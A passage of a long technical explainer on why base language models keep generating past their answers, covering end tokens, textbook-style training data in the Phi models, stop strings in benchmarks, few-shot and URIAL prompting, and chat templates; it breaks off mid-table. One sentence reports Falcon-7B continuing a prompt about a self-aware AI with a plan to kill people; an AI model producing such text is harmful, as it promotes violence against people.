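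The repaired model had no separate instruction-tuning stage, yet it added extra text after only 0.31% of its correct openings. This seems to conflict with the 20-question count, which predicts that a base model will usually continue past the answer.

This is partly because the model already behaved this way before the continued pretraining, when the figure was 0.18%. The repaired run preserved this behavior, while the masked run removed it. It is still unclear where the behavior came from, or whether the test exaggerated it.

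The test settings could explain much of it. The paper gives no prompt format, stop strings or extraction rule for BBH. But it labels the responses before and after extraction "resps" and "filtered_resps", as lm-evaluation-harness does, so the researchers probably used that tool or something based on it.

In one BBH configuration, the tool shows the model three worked examples before the real question, each ending with a sentence such as "So the answer is False." The tool stops generation at a blank line, a capital Q, or one of several other strings, and extracts the text after "the answer is" on the same line.

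Under these settings, a base model could keep generating text after its answer without losing points. The worked examples make the prompt look like a list of questions, so the likely continuation after an answer is a blank line and another "Q:". The software would cut the output at the blank line and pass only the answer to the scorer. The results would look the same if the model had picked the end token after its answer.

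Neither safeguard would have caught the masked model's extra text, because it began on the same line as the answer. The finance-forum response fits this explanation because, as printed in the paper, it breaks off just after the page title, where a web document would often have a blank line.

If Li and colleagues used settings like these, their results show that the repaired model no longer followed an answer with a new web document, but not how often it produced the end token. The lengths of the full responses don't show this either, because the stop strings would have shortened those too. A clearer test would give the repaired model single questions, with no worked examples or stop strings, and count how often it ended its output right after the answer.

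The training data may also have helped. The 200 billion tokens included synthetic text that Baidu had produced, but the paper doesn't say whether any of it consisted of instructions and responses. A second experiment in the same paper did include such data, with synthetic mathematics instructions making up 10 billion of its 100 billion training tokens. If the first run contained similar material, with each question and answer packed as a separate document, an end token would have followed each answer, and the model would have learned during pretraining to answer once and stop.

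## How the style of the training data shapes the extra text

Where end tokens appear in the training text affects how likely a base model is to stop after an answer. If it doesn't stop, the rest of the training text affects what it writes next. For example, Microsoft trained its Phi models largely on synthetic textbooks, and their extra text can read like a textbook page.

### The data behind the Phi models

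The series began in June 2023 with phi-1, a 1.3-billion-parameter model that writes Python code. Gunasekar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) argued in *Textbooks Are All You Need* that ordinary code from the web is poor teaching material, since much of it depends on other files or consists of routine settings. They wanted text that was clear, self-contained and instructive, like a good textbook. They had GPT-4 rate about 100,000 code samples for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and used it to select about 6 billion tokens of code. They also had GPT-3.5 write just under 1 billion tokens of Python textbooks and about 180 million tokens of exercises with solutions.

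One passage from these textbooks defines singular matrices, introduces a set of examples, and continues with "Example 1" and a short program. Each exercise gives a function's name and a description of what it should do, followed by the finished code. Gunasekar and colleagues packed their files in the standard way, into sequences of 2,048 tokens.

Phi-1.5 followed in September 2023. In *Textbooks Are All You Need II*, Li, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) kept the size and design of the network but extended the method from code to common sense and general knowledge. They reused phi-1's 7 billion tokens and added roughly 20 billion tokens of new synthetic, textbook-style text based on 20,000 chosen topics. Only the 6 billion tokens of selected code didn't come from another model. The new synthetic text supplied 80% of the 150 billion tokens in the training run, so the model went through it about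 six times.

Microsoft released Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters, at the end of 2023. Its model card, the information page published with the model, describes a dataset of 250 billion tokens that combines synthetic text from GPT-3.5 with filtered pages from two web collections. Training made several passes over this mixture, for a total of 1.4 trillion tokens, according to Microsoft Research's announcement, *Phi-2*. Neither document gives the proportions of synthetic and web text. Phi-1.5's dataset had about 30 billion tokens, or 12% of Phi-2's, so most of Phi-2's training data was new.

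### Exercises after the answer

Li and colleagues write that phi-1.5 "typically does not stop properly" and sometimes adds more text in the style of its training data. They attribute this to the lack of instruction tuning. In its phi-1.5 model card, Microsoft likewise attributes the irrelevant text after the main answer to phi-1.5 being a base model. In the Phi-2 card, Microsoft describes the same behaviour but attributes it to the "training dataset being primarily textbooks".

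For example, phi-1.5 was prompted to write a polite review complaining that a video game called "Random Game" was badly optimised and burned the writer's laptop. It produced a four-sentence review that was not especially polite but completed the task. It then generated "Exercise: Write a rude review", repeated the rest of the request word for word, and added "Answer:" and a second review, in which the writer seems to be complaining to somebody else who played the game. The extra text is slightly longer than the first review.

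The prompt doesn't contain the word "Exercise" or present the request as schoolwork, so the model most likely got the label from its training data, where writers could easily make the next exercise by changing one condition of a task.

Other samples from phi-1.5 end right after the answer, but the model may not have stopped there on its own. Microsoft says on the phi-1.5 model card that it cut one sample short for illustration.

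The prompt also influences the form of the extra text. In another sample on that card, Alice asks for suggestions on how to concentrate on her studies, and the prompt ends with the label for Bob's reply. The model has Bob suggest a timer, then writes seven more lines of conversation and adds a third speaker, Charlie. The output contains no exercises. A model can only use forms it learned from its training data, such as the web-document marker in the Baidu outputs, but the prompt affects which of those forms it uses.

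### Why exercises have two effects

Phi-1.5 could follow simple instructions and hold a basic conversation without any instruction tuning. Li and colleagues tentatively credit the "exercises and answers" in the synthetic textbooks in its training data. This is plausible because learning to predict an answer from an exercise is much the same task as learning to predict a response from an instruction, which is what instruction tuning trains a model to do.

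Results from phi-1 fit this account. The model solved 29% of the programming problems in HumanEval before training on its exercises, and 51% after a short additional stage on the exercises alone. However, Gunasekar and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Python functions, so their result doesn't show where phi-1.5's more general abilities came from.

A model also learns from exercises what comes after an answer. A textbook chapter that ends with ten exercises and their answers gives the model ten examples of answering one. But another question follows every answer except the last, as on the page of 20 questions. Training on the chapter therefore makes the model more likely both to answer a request and to invent another one afterwards.

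A different layout could instead teach a model to stop after an answer. *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data* (2024) includes a textbook template that asks for three to five passages, followed by one multiple-choice question with its answer and an explanation. If each generated text became a separate training document with its parts in that order, every document would end with an answer and its explanation. The looser instructions in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) ask for chapters or tutorials with definitions, examples and possibly exercises, so those documents could end in many ways.

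Both datasets would count as synthetic textbooks, yet a model could learn a quite different h, the chance of stopping after an answer, from each. To know what the Phi models learned, we would need to know how often an answer came last in a document. For commercial reasons, Gunasekar and colleagues withheld some details of how they generated their synthetic data, so outsiders can't easily work this out.

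### Do textbooks explain the failure to stop?

Microsoft's explanation for Phi-2 comes from the people who knew the data best, but it isn't based on a controlled comparison. Phi-2 also trained on web text, in an unknown proportion, and models trained mostly on web text produce extra text too. GPT-3 followed the moon-landing request with more requests, and Llama 2 followed its bar-exam answers with invented exam questions.

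In their work on harmful text, Li and colleagues compared how three models continued the start of a sentence about what an AI would do first on becoming self-aware. Falcon-7B, a model trained on web text, continued with a plan to kill people, then kept repeating its last sentence. Llama 2 7B continued with the AI wondering what it was, then also kept repeating its last sentence. Phi-1.5 wrote a short essay that introduced theory of mind, gave an example and drew a conclusion, repeating two earlier sentences almost word for word.

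All three models continued well past the end of the sentence in the prompt, but only phi-1.5 wrote like a textbook. We would expect this if the training data shaped the form of the continuation but didn't cause the failure to stop. However, this was only one prompt, and the two web-trained models were about five times as large as phi-1.5. The prompt also had no answer after which the models should obviously have stopped.

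#### The web-trained versions of phi-1.5

Li and colleagues built two models that could provide a better test, both with the same size and design as phi-1.5. They trained phi-1.5-web-only on filtered web text and code, with no synthetic text, and phi-1.5-web on roughly 40% web text, 20% code and 40% synthetic text.

If textbooks cause the failure to stop, phi-1.5-web-only should stop after its answers more often than phi-1.5. If textbooks affect only the form of the extra text, the web-only model should continue past its answers about as often, but with comments, links or other web material instead of exercises. Li and colleagues published samples only from phi-1.5, so the samples can't show which explanation is right.

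The phi models' benchmark scores are only weak evidence of how training data affects extra text. On SQuAD, which tests short answers taken from a passage, phi-1.5 matched the correct answer exactly 72% of the time and phi-1.5-web 74%. An output with extra text shouldn't count as an exact match, so either the models usually stopped after the answer or the testing software cut off the rest. The second seems more likely, given what Li and colleagues say about stopping. They give no SQuAD score for the web-only model. Falcon-7B scored 16% and Llama 2 7B scored 67%, so scores on this test can differ widely for reasons unrelated to synthetic textbooks.

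#### Changing where documents end

Another approach would be to change only the document boundaries. *Beyond Rephrasing* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did this with synthetic textbooks, although it studied benchmark scores rather than stopping. It compared training on whole books with training on the same text split into one document per section. With standard packing, a book of 50 sections would have one end token when kept whole and 50 when split.

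Cheng and colleagues describe generation as two draws, one that decides whether to stop and one that picks an ordinary token. Splitting the books should mainly affect the first draw, since the prose is identical. The two models should therefore produce similar extra text but differ in how often they produce it. This prediction is still untested.

Complete books raised benchmark scores by about one point on average. Developers who care about those scores therefore have a reason to keep synthetic books whole, even though this leaves fewer endings for the model to learn from.

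#### How much the textbooks explain

Textbook-style training data explains the form of the extra text well, including the "Exercise:" label in the review sample and the essay about theory of mind, neither of which the prompts asked for. It is a much weaker explanation for the failure to stop, because web-trained models also fail to stop. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to the lack of instruction tuning, an explanation that fits both kinds of model.

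Textbooks may still make the problem worse if they contain long runs of exercises. But the cause would then be how the exercises are arranged within documents, so a web page with a long list of questions would have the same effect.

### Base models that stop without answering

Some base models continue the prompt briefly and then stop, without ever giving an answer. Cheng and colleagues call these cases "completion traps". One of their prompts describes Clara, a student who works part-time alongside her classes, and asks for an original and creative solution to her problem. None of the three base models in their example offered one:

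| Base model | What it added to the prompt |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | An unfinished sentence about an approach to attracting donors |
| Llama 3.1 8B | A question about how Clara can decide what steps to take |
| Gemma 3 12B | Grading rules, with partial credit for good ideas that might work |

In the two-draw view, the models stopped on their own, but at the end of the assignment rather than the end of a solution. Llama's question and Gemma's grading rules could both appear on a worksheet before the space for the student's answer.

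These outputs are also a reason for some caution about the Phi samples. Clara's problem already reads like a school assignment, so a model may continue it in that style regardless of the share of textbooks in its training data. The "Exercise:" label is better evidence that textbooks influenced the output, because it followed a request for a game review.

Programming prompts could make the output end even sooner. Programmers often mark the beginning and end of code with a line of three backticks, known as a code fence. When a prompt ended with a closing fence, the base models frequently returned nothing. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a closing fence often marked the end of a document in the training data. If so, the end token was already likely before the model had written any code. The researchers removed the closing fences from the prompts so that the models would attempt the task.

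These base models also rarely reached the length limit. Cheng and colleagues sampled 10,000 outputs of up to 4,000 tokens for each model on each of four tasks. The share of base-model outputs that reached the limit was highest for Gemma 3 on programming, at 4.32%, and was below 1% for half of the twelve combinations of model and task. The highest share for the instruction-tuned versions was 0.12%.

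Outputs can contain a lot of extra text even when few of them reach the limit. With h fixed at 0.0008, only about 4% of outputs would still be running after 4,000 tokens, but the average output would be about 1,250 tokens long, which is enough for a short answer and several invented exercises. Measuring the extra text would require finding where each answer ended.

### Instruction data inside pretraining

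Developers of recent base models often include instructions and responses in the pretraining text. These models are still called base models because they have had no separate instruction tuning, but they may answer questions much more readily than GPT-3 did.

In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics questions with nothing else in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini then judged whether each response tried to answer the question or just continued it. The three Qwen2.5 models attempted an answer every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base did so least often, so Liu and colleagues called it a nearly pure base model. The Llama and DeepSeek models attempted answers more often when the prompt presented the question as part of a conversation between a user and an assistant.

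For the Qwen models, adding to the prompt could lower scores. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 38.2 on five mathematics benchmarks when the prompt contained only the question, and 23.8 when four worked examples came first. With the conversation prompt that helped the other model families, it averaged 0.0.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the Qwen developers pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, because the developers of Qwen2.5-Math are known to have used a chat model's data in pretraining. If so, a bare question would look like the start of a familiar kind of document, unlike a description of a conversation. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) also notes strong instruction-following in Qwen2.5 base models.

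The 100% figure covers only answering. Whether the models also learned to stop would depend on whether the developers made each question-answer pair a separate document or joined many pairs into one.

*It's All Training* (2026) gives more direct evidence that pretraining data can teach a model to answer. It compares models with 600 million parameters that differed only in their pretraining text. One was trained on a synthetic collection with instructions and answer formats built in, and the others on English Wikipedia or on educational PDFs from the web. Neither of the web-trained models gave valid multiple-choice answers until it was trained further on about 100,000 conversations and 40,000 test questions. The model trained on synthetic text didn't need this stage, though a model that gives a valid answer can still keep generating text after it.

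Instruction-like text may also get into the training data by accident. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, note that recent base models such as Llama may have trained on the outputs of other language models. They regard davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, as a relatively clean example from before this became likely. In their tests, base models given the first 500 words of a text continued it, while tuned models tended to treat it as a task and summarised it, rated it or answered questions in it.

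#### What Olmo 3's data contain

The Allen Institute for AI published unusually detailed figures for its model Olmo 3. In *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers describe a stage called midtraining, which comes after the main pretraining and uses about 100 billion selected tokens. They deliberately included instruction data to prepare the model for later tuning. Their counts of tokens and documents also give an idea of where the endings in this stage come from:

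| Material in midtraining | Share of tokens | Share of documents | Average tokens per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions made from Reddit discussions | 5.9% | 43% | 58 |
| Other synthetic questions and answers | 8.0% | 11% | 297 |
| Instruction datasets (Tülu 3 and Flan) | 6.1% | 7% | 375 |
| High-quality pages from a general web crawl | 22.5% | 8% | 1,224 |

Reddit documents average 58 tokens, so a typical one probably contains a single question and its answer. If an end token follows each document, as in standard packing, the first three rows account for about 61% of the endings in midtraining but 20% of the tokens. The model would then train on over 100 million short question-and-answer documents that finish with an end token, compared with about 18 million web pages from the general crawl.

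This should raise h after a short answer, perhaps by a lot if the model detects the format. The effect on Olmo 3's outputs is harder to judge because midtraining was small next to the main pretraining run of around 6 trillion tokens, and some of these documents may have contained several questions.

Olmo 3's developers also favoured web pages that resembled instruction data. For the main pretraining run, they graded pages with a classifier that had learned from instruction datasets, chatbot conversations and a collection of simple explanations as examples of good text, and they repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. The model may therefore have learned something about answering questions even from ordinary web text.

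#### Chat tokens before instruction tuning

Instruction datasets usually mark the start and end of each message with special tokens. *Olmo 3* removed these tokens from the Tülu 3 data and put a blank line between messages instead, after comparing the two formats in short training runs.

As a result, the model couldn't learn from the Tülu 3 data in midtraining to close its reply with a turn-end token. It could still learn to finish with the ordinary end token from conversations with one question and one response. In longer conversations, a blank line and the user's next message would follow the response, so the model could also learn to invent what the user says next.

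Other developers keep the special tokens. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes introducing markers for chat messages during midtraining, including one that closes the assistant's message. Until then, the network's internal representations of these tokens had kept their random starting values, which made training unstable for the larger model, M.1, but caused no trouble for the smaller one, XS.2.

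The developers solved the problem by setting each new token's initial representation to the average of those of the ordinary tokens that spell it. They then trained for 100 steps with most of the network held fixed, so that the new tokens could adjust first. After midtraining of this kind, a model may be able to end a reply with a turn-end token before any instruction tuning. It might not do so when given a bare question, because it learned the token in text laid out as a chat.

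## Getting a clean answer from a base model without training it

Without training the model, a developer can still change the prompt, the rule for picking tokens and the point at which the software cuts off the output. In *Irrelevant text generation while prompting*, a January 2024 thread on Hugging Face's website, the user ad6398 described a typical case in which Phi-2 explained photosynthesis as requested, then added irrelevant text. This happened with both greedy decoding and nucleus sampling, under a limit of 500 new tokens. ad6398 asked whether the solution was to guess a suitable limit for every question.

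### Length limits

Guessing a length limit works badly because the limit stops the model at a fixed point, regardless of what it has written. With a 100-token limit, a 20-token answer leaves room for 80 tokens of extra text, while a 150-token answer loses its last third.

A user of Codex, OpenAI's early code-writing model, reported the same problem in *How do I tell Codex to stop*, a post on OpenAI's forum. Codex wrote the requested function and then four unrelated ones. The user saw no point in a length limit because some good answers are long. Setting the temperature to 0, which amounts to greedy decoding, didn't help.

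A generous length limit is still useful because it can stop outputs that no other condition has ended. Forgather's *eos and generate stopping* explains that Hugging Face's library ends an output as soon as any one of its stopping conditions applies.

### Stop strings in a coding benchmark

HumanEval gives a model the opening of a Python function, including a description of what it should do, and runs tests on the code that the model adds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced the benchmark with five stop strings, because Codex would otherwise carry on with more functions or statements. Each string consists of a line break and the start of the next line:

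| Start of the new line | What it usually opens |
|---|---|
| `def` | Another function |
| `class` | A new class, which groups data and functions |
| `#` | A comment outside the function |
| `if` | Code that runs when someone starts the program |
| `print` | A line that displays a result |

The line break keeps these strings from cutting off most answers. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* (2024) points out that code inside a Python function is indented, so an "if" in the body doesn't directly follow a line break and the software ignores it. The same applies to a helper function nested inside the main one.

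Without stop strings, a model can keep generating text long after the answer. Cassano, Gouwar and colleagues (2022), in *MultiPL-E*, gave the code model InCoder only the first line of a function named "mean". InCoder wrote that function, then others for the variance, the standard deviation and more. It can continue up to its maximum of 2,048 tokens.

The list has to suit the material. For MBPP, another set of Python problems, *Self-Infilling Code Generation* (2023) added strings for test statements, code fences and the marker "[DONE]". The rules also depend on the programming language. In Java, a function sits inside a class, and both end with a closing brace. *Multi-lingual Evaluation of Code Generation Models* (2022) found that a model left to close the class itself might write another function first and run into the token limit. The researchers therefore cut the output at the function's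 closing brace and added the class's brace.

Some services accept only a few stop strings. *Explain-then-Translate* (2023) reports a maximum of four in OpenAI's interface, one fewer than HumanEval's list, and NVIDIA's *LM Harness Evaluation Type* gives the same maximum for its evaluation service. Developers can get around this limit by trimming the text after generation. In Northeastern University's assignment *Programming Capabilities*, students generate up to 300 tokens with a small base model, then cut the output wherever one of four strings first appears. This gives the same text as stopping generation there, but the computer still has to generate the tokens after that point.

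When a correct solution needs a second function at the left margin, HumanEval's stop strings cut that function off. *Explain-then-Translate* instead uses a script that checks the next line of text after each function ends. If that line opens another function, the script keeps that function. Otherwise, it discards the rest. This preserves solutions with several functions, but it would also keep InCoder's unwanted variance function.

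Stop strings also don't help when the model never writes an answer. A model might fill the function's body with "pass", a Python placeholder that does nothing, as if writing an exercise for students instead of solving one. *Tuning Language Models by Proxy* prevents this by setting the probability of "pass" and "..." to zero.

Researchers still clean up HumanEval outputs from models that can follow instructions. *Exploring the Limits of Pruning* (2026) prompts models for Python code only, with no explanations, examples, tests or formatting. A script then removes any other text, because leaving it in would make the solution fail.

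### When the stop string belongs in the answer

A stop string that is too common cuts off good answers. One version of the test for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, stopped generation at any colon. *Question about "until token" of huggingface inference method* shows the effect on a problem about average typing speed. The model added three speeds and wrote "divide by 3:", and the software cut the output there. The full solution reached the correct answer, 52, but the scorer never received that part. The maintainers of the public ranking that used this test couldn't fix the problem immediately because they lacked the computing power to retest more than 6,000 models.

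The same ranking had a worse problem with DROP, a test of reasoning about short passages. The stop string was a full stop, so an answer of 12.25 became 12. According to Hugging Face's post about the investigation, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, no model got a decimal answer right.

The full stop also came too late for many other answers. Stronger models copied the layout of the worked examples in the prompt, so they gave the answer, left a blank line and began a new passage. Generation continued to the first full stop in that passage. The scorer measured how many words the output shared with the correct answer, so the extra words lowered the score. The scorer also failed to recognise a number followed directly by a line break, which lowered scores further. One output began with the correct answer, 10, continued with a sentence about a 2011 census, and scored zero.

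Hugging Face cut each existing output at its first line break and rescored it, and the DROP scores then agreed much better with the models' results on other tests. Rescoring couldn't restore the decimals missing in about 10% of cases. A full correction would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, so the company removed DROP from the ranking.

Stop strings are little help when the extra text has no predictable opening, as when a travel answer runs into a newsletter advertisement.

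### Prompt formats

Labels such as "Question:" and "Answer:" in the prompt can make it easier to predict how any extra text will begin. A question without labels might come from a quiz, a forum or an essay list, and each would continue differently. The labels show where the answer belongs, and if the model keeps generating after it, the next label is a likely place to cut the output.

Microsoft suggests several prompt layouts for Phi-2. A user can enter the request alone, or put "Instruct:" before it and "Output:" on the next line, which Microsoft recommends for more concise answers. This layout doesn't guarantee that the model will stop. In ad6398's thread, one person noticed that the prompt used "Instruction:" instead of "Instruct:", but correcting the label gave similar results. Another person used Microsoft's layout and found that Phi-2 usually produced the end token but sometimes continued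 to the length limit. These anecdotes are consistent with the format raising h, the chance of stopping at each token, without ensuring that the model stops.

Microsoft also suggests prompting Phi-2 with named speakers, as in phi-1.5's conversation between Alice and Bob. The stop string "Alice:" would end the output when Alice speaks again, but not when the model introduces a new speaker such as Charlie.

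A prompt format that works well for one base model can work poorly for another, as Liu and colleagues' conversation prompt did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. People using a base model therefore need to test a format on that model and read some of the outputs.

The forum reply to the Codex user recommended opening a code fence in the prompt and using the closing fence as the stop string. The opening fence makes the model likely to write a closing one when the code is complete, however long the code is.

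### Why worked examples help

A few-shot prompt does more than labels because it shows the model finished answers. Suppose the prompt contains three short questions, each followed by a one-word answer and a blank line, and then asks for the capital of France. The examples make a long essay unlikely. They also make the model likely to follow its answer with a blank line and another "Q:", as in the BBH prompts, so the software can cut the output there.

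The examples may even lower h after the answer, because they make the text look like the middle of a long list. The model is still likely to continue, but the continuation is easy to remove.

Invented figures can illustrate why this is enough in practice. Suppose that 97% of outputs continue with the next "Q:", which takes three tokens, 1% stop by themselves, and 2% continue with something else until they reach a limit of 500 extra tokens. The average is about 13 extra tokens. In the earlier "Paris." example, which had the same limit and a 30% chance of stopping after the answer, the average was 276.

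Current evaluation software uses the same arrangement. One example is EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness, whose version *lm-eval 0.4.12* dates from May 2026. The harness's guide for new users, *Your First Task*, separates worked examples with a blank line, and its sample configuration for GSM8K stops generation at a blank line. The configuration also uses greedy decoding and labels each part of the prompt "Question:" or "Answer:".

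This setting would cut off a multi-paragraph solution after its first paragraph. *Self-Infilling Code Generation* avoided this on GSM8K by stopping only at three consecutive line breaks or a new "Q:". A typo can also disable a stop string. lm-evaluation-harness' *Common Pitfalls and Troubleshooting* warns that `\n` works as a line break only in double quotation marks. In single quotation marks, the software looks for a literal backslash followed by the letter n, which will rarely appear in an answer.

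### Retrieved examples

In *In-Context Alignment*, Han (2023) tested whether examples in the prompt could turn the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model into a general assistant. The examples came from a collection of 9,716 user requests, each with a response from GPT-3.5. For each new request, a search program found the most similar ones in the collection and added them to the prompt with their responses, up to 3,000 tokens. The prompt contained 9.4 examples on average, with the most relevant last. Generation stopped at an end token, a new "Question:" label or 1,000 tokens.

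Han sampled five responses to each of 300 test requests. GPT-4 then compared them with responses from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model tuned to follow instructions. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred Llama 2's response:

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | None | 11.4% |
| Llama 2 13B, base | 10.8 chosen at random | 62.9% |
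| Llama 2 13B, base | 9.4 similar to the request | 78.4% |
| Guanaco 13B, tuned on about 9,000 examples | None | 76.9% |
| Llama 2 13B, Meta's tuned chat version | None | 84.1% |

The retrieved examples raised the win rate nearly sevenfold. Random examples produced about three-quarters of that gain, so most of it didn't depend on the examples being about a similar subject. Even random examples could show the model that a response should follow each request, and roughly what a response looks like.

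When a user asked the base model to insult them, it sometimes refused and sometimes complied. Han suspected that this was because the retrieved examples in its context included both refusals and ordinary replies.

The win rates measure the quality of the text left after any cut at "Question:", not how often Llama 2 would have stopped without that string.

### URIAL, a constant prompt

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, replaced the search with a single prompt used for every request. They had found that base and tuned models mostly rank the same next token first, which suggested that a suitable prompt might be enough. Their method, URIAL, puts general instructions for an assistant before three worked examples labelled "# Query:" and "# Answer:". The examples cover renewable energy, questioning a suspect lawfully and a request for ways to torture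 a friend, which the assistant declines. The longer answers open with a greeting, give a numbered list and close politely.

The prompt is 1,011 tokens long. Since it never changes, the software can process it once and reuse the result, which isn't possible when every request uses new examples.

Lin and colleagues tested URIAL on 1,000 requests, including 200 meant to provoke harmful responses. GPT-4 and ChatGPT rated the outputs from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, clarity, factual accuracy, depth, engagement and safety. These are the results for Llama 2 7B:

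| Model and prompt | Average score | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Base, request in a simple template | 2.90 | 162 words |
| Base, plain examples | 3.18 | 87 words |
| Base, retrieved examples | 3.72 | 157 words |
| Base, URIAL | 4.33 | 200 words |
| Tuned chat version | 4.47 | 247 words |

The output lengths support the idea that examples set the form of an answer. Plain, brief examples roughly halved the length of the outputs, while URIAL's fuller examples made them longer than with no examples. Part of the gain in the average score came from safety, which URIAL raised from 1.57 to 4.29. But helpfulness also rose, from 3.05 to 4.22, slightly above the chat version's 4.10.

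Stronger base models scored higher with URIAL than their developers' tuned versions did. Mistral 7B scored 4.63 with URIAL and 4.44 after instruction tuning, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 4.74 with URIAL and 4.67 after tuning. Lin and colleagues didn't recommend URIAL as a general replacement for tuning, which they thought might remain necessary for programming, mathematics and agents.

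### How prompting compares with instruction tuning

URIAL did less well on a test that its developers hadn't created. In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) used MT-Bench, which scores a first response and a follow-up out of 10. The tuned version had a higher average than the base model with URIAL in all nine pairs they compared. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.13 with URIAL and 8.00 after tuning. The GPT-4 base model scored 6.50 with URIAL, and the released model scored 8.99.

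The follow-ups accounted for much of the difference. GPT-4's base model scored 7.96 on the first turn but 5.04 on the second. URIAL's examples each contain a single exchange, so nothing in the prompt shows how to continue a conversation. Examples with two exchanges raised Llama 3.1 8B's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44, but barely helped Mistral 7B.

Zhao and colleagues also found that decoding settings accounted for part of the base model's performance. With greedy decoding and a repetition penalty, a Mistral base model scored 6.61 on first responses without any examples, against 7.00 with URIAL. The tuned version did about equally well under all the settings they tried.

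They then took the examples apart. These are Llama 3.1 8B's first-response scores:

| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| No examples | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.83 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.95 |
| Questions with answers from unrelated categories | 3.73 |

Examples with only answers provided most of the benefit, which again suggests that the model mainly picks up the form of a response. Examples with only questions made the results worse than giving no examples. We would expect this if a list of unanswered questions makes another question more likely, as in GPT-3's moon-landing output, but we can't tell from the scores what the model wrote instead.

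More examples helped if they were high quality, but the gains levelled off after 10 to 30. When Zhao and colleagues used the same small set of good examples for both prompting and instruction tuning, the two methods gave about equally good first responses, but tuning was clearly better on follow-ups.

One exception is *RIDE* (2025), which chose its examples by analysing which features of a response mattered. With those examples, the first Mistral 7B base model beat its tuned version on three datasets. That tuned version is easy to match, since it led URIAL by only 0.18 points on MT-Bench, compared with 1.37 for the next release.

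Ponce and Etchegoyhen (2025), in *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning*, extended the comparison to smaller models and other languages. They used 1,000 requests from Lin and colleagues' test, with GPT-4 as the judge. The English results below average the five qualities other than safety:

| Model | Request only | URIAL | Tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.45 | 3.85 | 4.62 |
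| EuroLLM 9B | 3.78 | 4.27 | 4.29 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.99 | 2.70 | 4.20 |
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 1.68 | 2.96 | 3.28 |

Llama's tuned versions also had preference training, in which a model learns from comparisons between responses, but EuroLLM's didn't. The EuroLLM rows are therefore the fairer comparison between URIAL and instruction tuning alone. In those rows, URIAL scored close to the tuned models, particularly with the larger model. URIAL's scores fell in French and Spanish, while the tuned models' scores held steady.

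Ponce and Etchegoyhen also counted outputs that filled the 2,048-token limit or contained unrequested computer code. Given only the request, Llama 3.2 1B failed in one of these ways 23.75% of the time and EuroLLM 1.7B 37%, mostly by writing code. URIAL reduced Llama's rate to 13.4%, and the tuned version's rate was lower still. The count leaves out any output that added an invented question and then ended before the limit, so the share with extra text could be higher.

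## How instruction tuning teaches a model to answer once and end

Instruction tuning changes the network so that h, the chance of stopping, becomes high where an answer is complete, whereas prompts and stop strings only work around what the base model learned in pretraining. As Patel points out, the model still learns to predict the next token, but from a much smaller and better set of texts.

### Pairs and the objective

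Developers first collect instructions, each paired with a good response. Books, articles and web pages contain too little text in this form, according to Patel, so people often write both halves themselves or answer questions that users have asked online.

Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the objective for k pairs. Training adjusts the network to minimise

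L = (1/k) × [−log p(response₁ | instruction₁) − … − log p(responseₖ | instructionₖ)]

The vertical bar means "given", so L is the average penalty for predicting each response from its instruction. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the negative logarithm of that probability is the sum of the same token penalties that pretraining uses.

The response in this formula includes an end token, which Hewitt and colleagues place directly after the last word. To get a low penalty, the model must predict both the words and the end token well.

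Software often averages the loss over tokens instead of summing it. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka gives a version that divides the total by the number of response tokens. For the response "Paris.", the end token is one of three targets and has a third of the weight in the average. For a response of 500 tokens, it is one of 501 targets. If the software averages over all the response tokens in a batch, every end token has the same weight, but long responses still contribute many more of the other targets.

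### Chat templates

Before training, software has to turn each pair into a single sequence of tokens. It uses a fixed layout called a chat template, which marks who is speaking and where each message ends.

Ordinary labels such as "User:" can serve as markers, but they can also appear inside a message, as in Patel's example of a user who asks how the delimiter "User:" is typically used in model training. Developers therefore usually add special tokens to the vocabulary as markers. Typing a special token's name into a message shouldn't produce the token, because the software can treat the typed characters as ordinary text.

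The markers also determine what kind of text should come next. If someone types only "alligator and crocodile", a base model might finish the sentence. A chat model describes the two animals, because the template follows the user's words with a marker that opens the assistant's message.

The names of the markers don't seem to matter much. Hewitt and colleagues replaced the labels for user and assistant with the letters A and B, and their conclusions stayed the same. The model can learn what a marker does from its position in the training examples.

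Using the same layout as in training does matter. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* compares Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, two chat models tuned from the same base model. They use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that either would perform far worse with the wrong ones. Raschka says a mismatch can make a model repeat the user's words, write both sides of the conversation or stop in the wrong place.

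Two small differences between training and use cause problems even with the right template. First, a training example already contains the response, but in use the text ends with the user's message, and many templates then need an extra marker to open the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Second, some software adds special tokens to text the template has already formatted, so some of them appear twice.

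### Which tokens the model trains on

Here is one short pair in a simplified template. Real templates often add line breaks, and real vocabularies may split the words differently.

| Position | Token | Trained on? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Marker that opens the user's message | No |
| 2 | Capital | No |
| 3 | of | No |
| 4 | France | No |
| 5 | ? | No |
| 6 | Turn-end token | No |
| 7 | Marker that opens the assistant's message | No |
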